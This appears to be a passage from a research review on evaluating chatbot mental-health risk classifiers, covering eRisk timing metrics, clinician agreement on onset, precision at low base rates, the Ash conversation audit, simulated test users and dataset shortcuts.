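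This problem affects MindGuard's training labels but not its test labels. GLM-4.6 labelled the training data after receiving all of a user's messages at once. Farinhas and colleagues chose this method because they expected better labels, and they instructed GLM-4.6 to judge each message on its own content. The classifier may still have learned to flag some innocent messages because they came before a crisis in the training conversations, which could explain some of its false alarms on the test set.

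Clinicians can supply both kinds of judgement if the software shows them one message at a time and locks each label before showing the next. After the last message, they can give a separate verdict on the whole conversation. The Sword Health researchers did not collect such a verdict on risk, so a conversation that seemed risky to the psychologists only when taken as a whole would have counted as safe, and the system would have been scored as correct for not flagging it.

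## Measuring whether a warning comes in time

Suppose a user sends ten messages and clinicians want a safety response after the fifth. One classifier first flags the conversation at message 5, and another at message 10. Both have flagged a risky conversation, so they get the same sensitivity, specificity and F1. But with the slower classifier, the chatbot has answered five messages without a warning. Evaluators therefore also need to measure delay.

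### How eRisk releases posts

Much of the work on measuring delay comes from eRisk, a yearly competition on detecting mental health risks early from what people write online. It is part of CLEF, a European series of evaluation campaigns, and began in 2017 with a task on depression. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez, 2019) reports that eight research groups submitted 30 entries in the first year.

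*Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich, 2018) describes the 2017 data, which covers 135 Reddit users with self-declared diagnoses of depression and 752 controls. The organisers divided each person's messages into ten equal chunks and released one chunk a week, starting with the oldest. After each chunk, a team could wait for more messages or make a final classification of the person as depressed or not depressed.

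The chunks made delay hard to compare between people. The depressed users in the test set had written about 360 messages on average, so a typical first chunk held about 36 messages, but the first chunk for someone with only ten messages held one. Trotzek and colleagues also found a flaw in how the organisers chose the controls, who had all posted recently. The time of a person's last post alone identified depressed users with an F1 of 0.78, although a system could use this only after the final chunk.

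Since 2019, a server has released the posts one at a time, as Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*. A team must submit its decisions before it receives more posts. It can later raise an alert about someone it has not flagged, but it cannot withdraw an alert.

eRisk's labels apply to people and do not mark when anyone became ill, so its metrics count from the first message instead of from onset. In the 2025 test data, the depressed users' discussions spanned more than four and a half years on average, and some of these people may have been well for much of that time.

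### ERDE, an error score with a deadline

ERDE (early risk detection error) dates from 2016, when Losada and Crestani introduced it together with the first eRisk dataset. It assigns each person a cost and averages the costs over everyone in the test, so lower scores are better. Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, gives these costs:

| Person and decision | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Depressed, no alert | 1 |
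| Depressed, alert after k messages | 1 − 1/(1 + e^(k − o)) |
| Control, alert | 0.1296 |
| Control, no alert | 0 |

Here k is the number of messages the system has read before the alert, and o sets the deadline. The delay penalty reaches 0.5 when k equals o. With o = 5, the penalty for a correct alert is 0.12 at message 3 and 0.95 at message 8, which is nearly as large as the penalty for missing the person.

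For example, suppose a system is tested on two depressed people and eight controls. It flags one depressed person at message 3, misses the other and wrongly flags one control. Its ERDE is (0.12 + 1 + 0.13) ÷ 10, or about 0.125.

Under these weights, one missed person counts as much as nearly eight false alarms. That may be reasonable if an alert only displays a crisis line number, but not if it notifies a relative. The false-alarm weight of 0.1296 matches the share of depressed users in the 2017 test data (52 of 401), so it reflects how common depression was in that dataset, not how much harm a false alarm does.

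Parapar and colleagues criticize ERDE because its penalty for delay rises to 1 very quickly and because even a perfect system does not get an error of 0, since an alert at the first message is still penalized (0.02 when o = 5). They also consider the result hard to interpret.

The penalty rises just as steeply when the deadline is later. With o = 50, it is 0.007 at message 45 and 0.993 at message 55. Alerts at messages 8 and 40 therefore receive practically the same penalty, but delaying an alert from message 45 to message 55 turns a success into a failure.

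Trotzek and colleagues proposed a variant that measures the percentage of a person's messages read before the alert, which gives everyone equal weight. Parapar and colleagues object that nobody knows in advance how much a person will write. The same objection applies to chatbots, because an operator cannot tell whether message 8 is the middle or the end of a conversation.

### Latency-weighted F1

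Since 2019, eRisk has also reported latency-weighted F1, a score that Sadeque and colleagues proposed. It multiplies F1 by a speed factor:

penalty(k) = −1 + 2/(1 + e^(−p(k − 1)))

speed = 1 − median penalty

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

The penalty is 0 for an alert at the first message and approaches 1 for very late alerts. The parameter p controls how fast the penalty grows, and eRisk uses 0.0078. The next table compares the penalty with ERDE's delay cost at both deadlines eRisk reports.

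| Alert at message | ERDE, o = 5 | ERDE, o = 50 | Latency penalty |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 142 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Latency-weighted F1 at eRisk's setting is far too lenient for chats, which is the opposite of the problem with an early ERDE deadline. A classifier that always waited until message 17 to warn, about the average length of a MindGuard test conversation, would lose only 6% of its F1.

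An evaluator could choose a stricter setting. Sadeque and colleagues set p so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at the median number of posts, m. This makes p equal to ln 3 ÷ (m − 1), or about 0.069 when m is 17. An alert at message 8 would then incur a penalty of 0.24.

Researchers also disagree about whose delays to include. Sadeque and colleagues included every depressed person, but Parapar and colleagues argue that there is no alert to time when a system misses someone, so eRisk includes only the depressed people the system finds. The speed factor can therefore be misleading on its own. One 2025 entry found about one of the 102 depressed users and had a perfect speed of 1.00, although its F1 was 0.02.

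The median can hide long delays too. If a system flags 51 people at their first message and 49 at their 400th, its speed score is still 1.00. The 49 people flagged late could all be people whose risk built up gradually.

### Fast detection on Reddit

In 2025, the organisers began releasing whole Reddit discussions, including other people's comments, one discussion per round. Twelve teams took part, and the test covered 102 depressed users and 807 controls. The table shows five entries that illustrate how the metrics differ. The percentages of controls are approximate because they were calculated from rounded precision and recall.

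| Team and run | Depressed users found | Controls flagged | Median round of alert | ERDE, o = 5 | Latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HIT-SCIR, run 4 | 94% | 4% | 8 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| HIT-SCIR, run 0 | 96% | 5% | 4 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Lotu-ixa, run 3 | 78% | 9% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Lotu-ixa, run 4 | 100% | 72% | 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| COTECMAR-UTB, run 1 | 1% | under 1% | 1 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

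HIT-SCIR's run 4 had the best F1 in the competition, 0.85. But its ERDE with the early deadline was the same as that of a system that flagged nearly three quarters of the controls, and only slightly better than that of a system that found almost no cases. Latency-weighted F1 separates these entries much more sensibly, mainly because it is close to ordinary F1 when most alerts come early.

In 2026, the team HUGETIME had the best F1, 0.83, with a median alert at round 9. UNED-GELP had an F1 of 0.82, with a median alert at round 4. Both had a latency-weighted F1 of 0.81.

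The choice of metric can reverse a comparison, as it did for two of Chiu's entries. One used a fixed threshold to decide when to raise an alert, and the other used a small model trained to make that decision. The trained model had the better ERDE with o = 50 (0.07 against 0.08) but the worse latency-weighted F1 (0.67 against 0.70). Chiu concludes that the trained model did better on the test set, but this is true only under ERDE.

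A system designed for these metrics may also be unsuitable for a chatbot. Both entries required three confident rounds in a row and could not raise an alert before round 5. These rules reduce false alarms from a single emotional post and add no penalty under ERDE with o = 50. But if a chatbot user disclosed a suicide plan in their first message, a guardrail with the same rules could not raise an alert until the fifth message at the earliest.

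A round in eRisk also contains far more text than a chat message. In 2025, the depressed users' discussions averaged about 65 comments of 34 words each, so eight rounds contain roughly 17,600 words. At these users' average pace, eight rounds take about a month.

The systems may succeed early because many depressed users write differently from controls throughout, so there is no change to detect. After the first round, the ten people HIT-SCIR ranked as most at risk were all depressed. Chiu's errors fit this explanation. In validation, nine controls triggered confident alerts within seven rounds because they wrote with empathy about depression or described their own past episodes. Three depressed users never received a probability above 0.30, even after hundreds of rounds. Good results on this task are therefore weak evidence that a system can detect when someone's risk rises.

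### Interviews with simulated personas

eRisk has also tested systems in conversation. In 2025, its organisers built 12 simulated people with GPT-4o, and teams interviewed them to estimate their scores on the BDI-II, a depression questionnaire with 21 items and a maximum of 63 points. Three clinicians had agreed on each persona's score and main symptoms after reading the posts on which it was based. The best entry, from SINAI-UJA, was about four points off on average, but it identified only 29% of the main symptoms.

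The 2026 task had 20 personas, built on a small open model, and a limited number of turns. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (Gong and Guecha, 2026) reports official results for several of the 21 teams that completed it. Gong and Guecha's best run and the leading run, from pjmathematician, both placed 55% of the personas in the correct severity category. After a discount for long conversations, Gong and Guecha's run scored 0.249 and pjmathematician's scored 0.387. The two teams averaged 11.5 and 6.0 messages per conversation, respectively.

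The personas were sometimes hard to assess. One had a true score of 6, in the minimal range, but Gong and Guecha's first run gave it 28, which is moderate. Another denied being hard on itself in one session but said "definitely harder on myself" in a different one. The timing of a sign therefore depends partly on chance and on what the interviewer asks.

These tasks measure how efficiently a system can question someone. A guardrail classifier cannot ask questions, so it can be late only relative to what the user has already written. CLEF's *eRisk* page describes the persona task as finding active symptoms "within a limited conversational window", which again measures time from the start of the conversation.

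### Delay from onset

Counting delay from the first message makes sense if the person was at risk from the start, but not if the risk develops during the conversation. If clinicians place the onset at message 6, an alarm at message 8 is two messages late. ERDE with o = 5 gives that alarm a delay cost of 0.95, the same as if the user had announced a suicide plan in message 1. Latency-weighted F1 also ignores when the risk began, but at eRisk's setting it hardly penalises either alarm.

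Delay from onset avoids this:

delay = number of the first flagged message − number of the onset message

A delay of 0 means the warning is on time, a positive delay means it is late, and a negative delay means it is early. The next table applies both measures to the ten-message conversation that begins with a request for help with an email, where clinicians might place the onset at message 5 or message 7.

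| First alarm | ERDE delay cost, o = 5 | Delay if onset is message 5 | Delay if onset is message 7 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Message 1 | 0.02 | −4 | −6 |
| Message 5 | 0.50 | 0 | −2 |
| Message 7 | 0.88 | 2 | 0 |
| Message 10 | 0.99 | 5 | 3 |

ERDE favours the alarm at message 1, when the user has only asked for help with an email. A classifier that raised an alarm there would probably flag many other people who want a week off. An alarm at message 7 receives a penalty of 0.88, even if that message is the onset.

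Evaluators should report early and late alarms separately, because averaging them can hide both errors. If a classifier is four messages early in one conversation and four messages late in another, its average delay is 0, even though it raised one alarm without good reason and left one person waiting. Recording the first flag at or after the onset is also useful. If the classifier flags a joke in message 2 and then the onset in message 7, an operator that responds to each flag gets a warning on time, while one that shows a single banner at the first flag shows it five messages before the onset.

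Conversations that the classifier misses have no delay to measure, but leaving them out would make it look faster whenever it missed a difficult case. A better method is to choose several deadlines and calculate the share of all risky conversations that the classifier has flagged by each one. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, the Sword Health study, contains enough detail to do this for 264 risky conversations, counting from the first message that any psychologist flagged.

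| Deadline | Conversations flagged by then | Share of 264 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before onset | 5 | 1.9% |
| At onset | 151 | 57.2% |
| One message after onset | 188 | 71.2% |
| End of conversation | 243 | 92.0% |

The system's first flag matched the onset in 146 conversations (55.3%), came one message late in 37 (14.0%), and came two or more messages late in 55 (20.8%). The system presumably missed 21 conversations, since its sensitivity of 0.92 corresponds to flagging 243 of 264. An operator that needs a warning by the onset would get one in only 57% of these conversations, even though the system eventually flagged nearly all of them.

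These shares also depend on how much of the conversation follows the onset. If the onset is the second-last message, a classifier can be at most one message late before the case counts as a miss. Evaluators should therefore report how many messages usually follow the onset, especially when they compare datasets.

### Delay at a fixed false-alarm rate

Any classifier can raise an alarm sooner if its threshold is lowered, but it will also flag more people who are safe. In the ten-message conversation, the scores that take the history into account first pass 0.5 at message 7. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 moves the alarm to message 5, and lowering it to 0.3 moves it to message 4.

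Two classifiers' delays are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. An evaluator can use one set of safe conversations to find the threshold at which each classifier wrongly flags, say, 5% of them. With those thresholds fixed, the evaluator then measures the delay on new risky conversations and the false-alarm rate on new safe ones. Statisticians use much the same approach to compare methods for detecting a change in a series of measurements.

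In the eRisk results, Lotu-ixa's run 3 typically raised its alerts seven rounds earlier than HIT-SCIR's run 4, but it flagged more than twice as many controls and found fewer depressed users. The results do not show which system would be faster if both flagged 4% of controls. HIT-SCIR's two runs are easier to compare because they used the same approach except for their rules for raising alerts. Run 0 was four rounds faster than run 4 and flagged about 5% of controls instead of 4%.

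A system that warned as quickly as the Sword Health system but had a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 15% would be much better, and a slightly slower system might also be preferable if it raised far fewer false alarms. The study reports timing at only one setting, so readers cannot see how much earlier warnings would come if the operator accepted more false alarms.

### How closely psychologists agree on the onset

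To measure how long after onset a warning comes, researchers must be able to identify the onset. In the Sword Health study, at least two psychologists saw risk in 426 conversations. They chose the same message as the onset in 261 of these (61.3%), were one message apart in 57 (13.4%) and were further apart in 108 (25.4%).

In the 108 harder cases, the psychologists differed by an estimated average of nearly four messages. The mean difference across all 426 conversations was 1.11 messages, or about 473 messages in total. Subtracting 57 for the 57 conversations with a difference of one leaves about 416 for the 108 harder cases. A difference of nearly four messages is substantial in conversations with a median length of 13.

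There may therefore be two kinds of conversation. In most, the user writes something that makes the need for a response clear, and nearly all the psychologists react to it. In the others, signs accumulate, and the psychologists reach their thresholds at different points. These conversations probably have no true onset if "onset" means the moment the user's condition changed. That matters less if the label records when a response is due, because a classifier that never raised an alarm would still be wrong by every psychologist's standard.

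A classifier can also look late because of how researchers combine the psychologists' choices. The Sword Health researchers measured the system's delay from the earliest message that any psychologist flagged. With three or five psychologists per conversation, the most cautious one about that user tends to make the earliest choice.

An invented example shows the size of this effect. Each psychologist independently places the onset at message 6 with a probability of 75%, at message 7 with 15% and at message 8 with 10%. Two psychologists agree about 60% of the time, close to the figure in the study. Compared with one psychologist, a classifier that placed the onset with the same probabilities would be late in about 20% of conversations and early in about 20%. Compared with the earliest of three psychologists, it would be late in about 25% and early in only about 1%.

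The Sword Health system flagged 243 conversations, 92 of them (38%) late and 2% early. Using the earliest choice probably explains much of this imbalance, but the system also seems to have been somewhat slow. The researchers treat the remaining delay as a target for improvement. They could separate the two effects by comparing the system with each psychologist individually, then comparing each psychologist with the others in the same way.

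### Tolerance windows

If psychologists often disagree by one message about when risk begins, a test should not treat a one-message difference as a clear error. Researchers can define a tolerance window around the onset and count any first alarm inside it as on time. They can use the amount of disagreement between psychologists to determine how wide the window has to be.

| Window around the onset | Conversations in which the psychologists' choices fall within it |
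|---|---:|
| Same message only | 61.3% |
| One message either way | 74.6% |

By this measure, the Sword Health system performs about as well as the psychologists on the conversations that it flagged. Its first alarm was within one message of the onset in 75% to 77% of them. The figure is a range because some of the five early alarms may have been only one message early. Over all 264 risky conversations, including the 21 that the system apparently missed, the figure is 69% to 71%.

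Widening the window to cover nearly all of the disagreement would make the test too easy. In the harder conversations, the disagreement averages nearly four messages, and a window of four messages either way spans nine. In a 13-message conversation, an alarm raised at random would fall inside that window up to 69% of the time. Even with a window of one message either way, a random alarm has a 23% chance. Evaluators should publish the random alarm's success rate next to the classifier's result, and also test a simple rule such as always raising the alarm at message 6.

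A window that varies between conversations solves most of this problem. It can run from the earliest onset that any clinician chose to the latest. For the ten-message conversation, it covers messages 5 to 7, so an alarm at message 4 is one message early and an alarm at message 8 is one message late. When all the clinicians choose the same message, the window contains only that message, which makes the test strict. The window is also one message long when only one clinician saw any risk, but only because there is no other onset to compare, so evaluators should report those conversations separately.

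The organisers of the 2022 CLPsych competition used windows for a similar purpose, to score how well systems found changes of mood in Reddit timelines. They counted a predicted switch or escalation as correct if the annotators had marked the same kind of change within a set number of posts. Window-based precision is the share of predicted changes that have a matching marked change within the window, and window-based recall is the share of marked changes that have a matching prediction within it. If the annotators marked a switch at post 10 and a system predicted one at post 12, the system would get no credit in an ordinary post-by-post score but full credit with a window of two posts. The organisers also measured coverage, the overlap between the stretch of posts a system marked and the stretch the annotators marked.

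These scores suit researchers who study a finished timeline, for whom a detection two posts early is as good as one two posts late. Guardrail classifiers need a window with different limits for early and late warnings. The early limit should depend on how soon a clinician would consider a response justified, and the late limit on how long the person can safely wait. Disagreement between clinicians helps set the early limit, but it cannot show that waiting is safe.

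How late a warning can come and still be in time also depends on the safety measure it triggers. If a flag changes how the chatbot replies, each message of delay means another reply without that protection. If the flag sends the case to a human reviewer who may take an hour, waiting ten seconds for one more message makes little difference. But the next message may come the following morning, or never, so evaluators should record the delay in minutes as well as in messages.

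## From test conversations to real use

Test sets contain a much higher proportion of people in danger than ordinary use does. Psychologists saw risk in 264 of the 400 conversations (66%) on which Sword Health tested its detection system. The proportion was high because the researchers had deliberately drawn equal numbers of self-harm, harm-to-others and safe profiles. The system's precision was 0.92 in that test, but it would be far lower in ordinary use, even if the system recognised risky and safe conversations as well as it did in the test.

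### Precision when risk is rare

The projection for the Verily filter showed how precision falls as crises become rarer. The same calculation works for any base rate:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all conversations that are risky and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are safe but flagged by mistake. The table applies the Sword system's sensitivity of 0.92 and specificity of 0.85 to 10,000 conversations at four base rates.

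| Base rate | Risky conversations flagged | Safe conversations flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 66% | 6,072 | 510 | 92% |
| 10% | 920 | 1,350 | 41% |
| 1% | 92 | 1,485 | 6% |
| 0.15% | 14 | 1,498 | 0.9% |

The last row uses OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share of conversations with such signs is presumably lower, because those users also talk to ChatGPT about other things.

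For half of the flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the system could flag no more than 0.93% of safe conversations, one-sixteenth of its rate in the test.

The 6% is only a rough guide, because specificity would probably change too. The Sword profiles came from Reddit posts in a dataset about crises, and about 38% of the simulated patients had moderate to severe symptoms of depression. People who want a recipe or help with a spreadsheet should set off fewer false alarms than these patients did. But sensitivity could fall if real users express themselves less clearly than simulated ones.

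When precision is low, the chatbot's effect on users who are not at risk also matters more. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* evaluates the chatbot's safety responses only in conversations where a psychologist saw risk. At a base rate of 1%, about 94% of the users who received a safety response would not be at risk, and the study did not assess how the responses affect such users.

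### Twenty thousand conversations with Ash

An operator can measure its own base rate and error rates by auditing real conversations. *Beyond Simulations* describes such an audit of Ash, made by Slingshot AI. The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research.

A classifier displays Ash's crisis banner, and the chatbot itself can also offer crisis resources, such as the US crisis line 988. The researchers wanted to find conversations in which both had failed.

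The researchers first had a language model read each conversation four times and judge each time whether the user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In September, one positive verdict out of four was enough to flag a conversation. That produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three.

Next, the researchers set aside the flagged conversations that Ash's own classifier had also detected. Two psychologists read the rest. They agreed in 97% of cases, and a third psychologist settled the disagreements.

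| | September | December | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also detected by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chatbot had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| No crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier missed 80 conversations in which clinicians confirmed risk. Nobody checked how many of the 456 conversations it detected were truly risky. If all of them were, it found 456 of the 536 risky conversations that the judge had flagged, or 85%, and any false alarms among the 456 would lower that share.

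The chatbot made up for most of these misses. One user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the risk, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. A separate classifier can therefore fail without leaving the user unprotected, as long as the chatbot does not fail in the same conversation.

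The three remaining failures all concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user made an ambiguous reference to it at the end of the conversation. In another, the chatbot persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no crisis line number. In the third, it calmed the user without mentioning resources that the user had received a week earlier.

The study divides these three failures by the 800 flagged conversations and reports a failure rate of 0.38%. This understates the rate among risky conversations, because clinicians found no risk in 264 of the 800. Among risky conversations that the judge flagged, the failure rate is between 0.56% and 3.75%. The upper bound counts only the 80 confirmed cases (3 of 80), while the lower bound assumes that all 456 conversations the classifier detected were also risky (3 of 536).

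The count also depends on the judge's instructions, which were fairly strict about what to flag. Hopelessness alone was not enough, and an occasional wish not to wake up counted only alongside another warning sign. A judge that flagged every wish to be dead, the lowest level of the C-SSRS, would probably have sent more conversations to the clinicians. The instructions also stated that Ash's system had not flagged the conversation. This was untrue for at least 456 conversations and may have influenced the verdicts.

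### The rule of three

The researchers also drew 600 of the 20,000 conversations at random and gave them to clinicians who did not know the verdicts of the judge or the classifier. The clinicians found risk in six, or 1%. The chatbot had given crisis resources in all six, so the sample contained no failures.

A sample without failures does not prove that failures never happen. If a share p of all conversations are failures, the chance of finding none in n random conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

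(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If clinicians read 600 conversations and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 samples of that size would be free of failures. To lower the limit to 0.05%, clinicians would have to read 6,000 conversations and still find no failures.

The 0.5% limit looks low because it is a share of all conversations, and only about 1% of them showed risk. Even a chatbot that never gave crisis resources would fail in only about 1% of conversations. The six risky conversations are the relevant sample for judging how Ash treats people at risk. A chatbot that gave resources in only 61% of such conversations would still have a 5% chance of doing so in all six, since 0.61⁶ is about 0.05.

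The judge's sensitivity is uncertain for the same reason. It flagged all six risky conversations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 54.1% to 100%. A judge with 80% sensitivity would flag all six about a quarter of the time. Risk is so rare that clinicians would have to read around 10,000 random conversations to find 100 risky ones and estimate sensitivity well.

The sample gives a much better estimate of specificity, because it contains 594 safe conversations. The judge wrongly flagged five of them, for a specificity of 99.2%. Its precision was 6 of 11, or 54.5%. This precision is good enough for deciding which conversations a clinician should read, but not for notifying relatives. Precision would be lower on a chatbot with fewer users at risk. If 0.1% of conversations were risky and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would be at most about 11%.

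### Misses that nobody checks for

Apart from the random sample, clinicians read only conversations that the judge had flagged. Their review of flagged conversations could reveal risks that the classifier missed, but not those that the judge missed. If the judge detected no obvious sign of risk in a conversation outside that sample, no clinician read it, and the audit in effect counted it as safe.

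Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are risky and a judge flags 60 of those 100. Clinicians who read only the flagged conversations will confirm 60 cases and find no misses, so the judge's sensitivity will appear to be 100% when it is really 60%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Reading more of the flagged conversations cannot correct it, because the other 40 cases were never flagged.

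The Ash researchers reduced this problem in two ways. In September, clinicians could review conversations that had received only one or two positive verdicts out of four. None of those 318 conversations was a failure, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.94% on their failure rate. This is useful evidence about conversations just below the December threshold, but another 9,424 September conversations received no positive verdicts.

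The random sample also included 589 conversations that the judge had not flagged, and clinicians found no risk in any of them. The upper limit on the share that were risky is again about 0.5%, which would amount to nearly 100 of the 19,200 conversations that the judge had not flagged. The audit confirmed 80 misses by the classifier, so the judge and the reviewers could both have missed more risky conversations than the audit found.

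The study's own adjustment for these hidden cases is more optimistic. It divides the three known failures by the judge's sensitivity, which gives 3 to 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations. This assumes that Ash fails no more often in conversations the judge misses than in those it catches. That assumption is doubtful because the judge and the chatbot are both language models, so a hint too subtle for one may also be too subtle for the other.

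A better audit would have clinicians also read a random sample of the unflagged conversations and weight each case they find by the number of conversations it represents. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 20,000 conversations and clinicians confirm risk in 270 of them. They then read a random tenth of the other 19,500 and find two risky ones. Each represents ten, so the judge missed an estimated 20 cases and its estimated sensitivity is 270 ÷ 290, or 93%. Reading only the flagged conversations would have suggested a sensitivity of 100%. The 93% estimate is still imprecise, since the true number of missed cases could be between about 2 and 72.

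Even this method cannot find people who are in danger but write nothing to suggest it. The Ash audit also covers only people who agreed to share their data. They may trust the chatbot more than those who refused, or they may be more or less distressed.

### How realistic test conversations are

Few researchers have access to thousands of real conversations, so most test sets contain substitutes. A language model can simulate the user, or a clinician can either act as a patient in a live conversation or write both sides.

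Simulated users are the cheapest source of test conversations, but clinicians have mixed views of their realism. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations from VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 4 for how realistically the simulated user presented as someone with mental health concerns and 3 for how realistically the user communicated. The mean rating for communication was 2.5 when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user and 3.2 when Gemini 3 did. The clinicians' main complaint was that the simulated users repeated themselves. The VERA-MH developers have since given the simulated users a memory of what they had already written.

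The simulated users also often failed to follow their instructions. The researchers assigned each one a level of suicide risk and a level of disclosure, meaning how openly it should talk about suicidal thoughts. The clinicians' ratings matched the assigned risk level 71.6% of the time. When the two differed, the clinicians nearly always rated the risk lower. Using the assigned risk levels as labels would therefore penalize classifiers for missing risk that clinicians could not see either.

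For disclosure, the ratings matched only 36.5% of the time, which is close to what guessing among three levels would achieve. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch reduces confidence in the test, because risk is hardest to detect in people who disclose little. Before reporting good results on "low-disclosure" users, researchers should confirm that clinicians also considered those users reticent.

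The clinicians who rated realism know how patients talk in therapy, but people may write differently to a chatbot. To test realism more directly, researchers could mix real and simulated conversations and see whether clinicians, or a simple classifier, can tell them apart.

Clinicians who act as patients, as psychologists did for the MindGuard test set, can react naturally to a chatbot's replies. But they know which signs their colleagues look for, and may include them even when trying to be subtle. They also continue the conversation for as long as the instructions require, whereas someone in distress may send a few words and leave.

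The same concern applies to conversations that clinicians write in full. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler et al., 2026) tested a system called ASTRA on 100 such therapy conversations, each roughly 15 to 60 turns long. ASTRA gives GPT-5-Chat the complete conversation and definitions of eight kinds of problem, four in the user's messages and four in the AI therapist's. The writers had instructions to make about half the problems subtle, such as a user calling life pointless.

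ASTRA identified all 21 conversations in which the user indicated thoughts of self-harm and raised no false alarms in the other 79. It did less well on the therapist's behaviour, finding about 17 of the 23 conversations in which the therapist responded badly to such thoughts. The human raters who provided the reference standard received the same definitions as ASTRA, so the comparison is a fair test of whether ASTRA can apply them, but other clinicians might define the problems differently.

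ASTRA raised no false alarms in 79 safe conversations, but a test that small cannot rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.8% (3 ÷ 79, by the rule of three). At a base rate of 1%, that would mean nearly four false alarms for every correct flag, even if ASTRA never missed anyone. Szoke and colleagues state that their results do not show that ASTRA is ready for real use.

Performance can also fall when test material is less like the training material. In July 2026, the Canadian research institute Mila (2026) and the nonprofit ROOST released an early version of a guardrail that checks whether a chatbot's replies encourage or assist suicide. Its results show how the choice of test items affects a score, but not how well the guardrail would detect a user's risk, because it reviews one reply at a time and does not assess the user's messages.

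According to ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, the classifier had an F1 of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples held out from its training data. On a smaller set of handwritten examples with indirect and coded language, its recall was about 0.89. An F1 of 0.99 requires a recall of at least about 0.98, so the classifier missed at most about 2% of harmful replies in the synthetic set, compared with about 11% in the handwritten set. Held-out synthetic examples only test whether a classifier can handle new items of the same kind, not language that the generator never produces. ROOST lists checking the dataset against real chatbot output as work still to do.

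### Shortcuts in test sets

A classifier can also score well by detecting an accidental difference between the risky and safe conversations in a test set, such as length. In CoSafe, each risky conversation has three user messages and each safe conversation has one, so a classifier could separate them by message count alone.

A classifier can benefit from differences in conversation length without counting messages. Suppose it gives every message a random score, and the evaluator uses the highest score in each conversation. If every risky conversation has three messages and every other conversation has one, comparing one of each involves four scores, each equally likely to be the highest. Three of them belong to the risky conversation, so it has the highest score three times out of four. The AUROC is therefore 0.75, even though the scores are unrelated to risk.

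The remedy is to match risky and safe conversations on length and topic, as Mishra and colleagues did in their test set. A classifier then has to detect signs of danger to tell them apart.

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) uses matched conversations to test chatbots' replies. In each 25-turn script, a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or cooking with leftover pasta. One version adds one sign of distress at each of turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. A second version puts all five signs in turn 21, and a control version leaves them out. Everything else the user writes is the same.

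This design would also suit classifiers. If a classifier flagged the version with all the signs together but missed the one with the signs spread out, it would have trouble detecting risk that accumulates over a conversation. Message length would still offer a small shortcut for telling the risky versions from the control, because the added signs of distress make the user's messages longer. Researchers could remove this shortcut by adding harmless sentences of similar length to the control.

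If risky conversations are longer in ordinary use, matching conversations on length removes information that a classifier could legitimately use. But a classifier that relied on length would also flag students who spend an evening on their homework. Evaluators can report results on both matched and unmatched conversations to show how much of the performance depends on length.

Other shortcuts are harder to foresee. In the first eRisk competition, the time of a person's last post strongly predicted the correct label. If risky conversations come from one language model and safe ones from another, a classifier may learn to recognise each model's style. A useful check is to train a simple classifier on features that should not matter, such as the number of words or the source of the conversation. If its AUROC is well above 0.5, the test set has a shortcut that more sophisticated classifiers may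 also exploit.

### Developers who test their own products

Most of these studies come from the organisations that built the systems or tests they evaluate. The table shows who was responsible for each study and how common risk was in its conversations.

| Study | User's messages | Conversations with risk | Who ran it | Funding |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* | Simulated | 66% | Nine Sword Health employees and a paid adviser | Sword Health and the European Union |
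| *Beyond Simulations* | Real | 1% of the random sample | Four Slingshot AI employees and two university researchers | US government health grants and Slingshot AI |
| Bentley and colleagues | Simulated | 86% of clinicians' ratings | Spring Health employees who own shares in the company | Spring Health |
| Szoke and colleagues | Written by clinicians | 21% for user self-harm | A team led from Rush University Medical Center | A family foundation, the US Department of Defense and veterans' groups |

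Mila and ROOST also tested their own guardrail. Both are nonprofits, and Mila has support from the governments of Canada and Quebec, but they too have reason to want their first joint product to do well.

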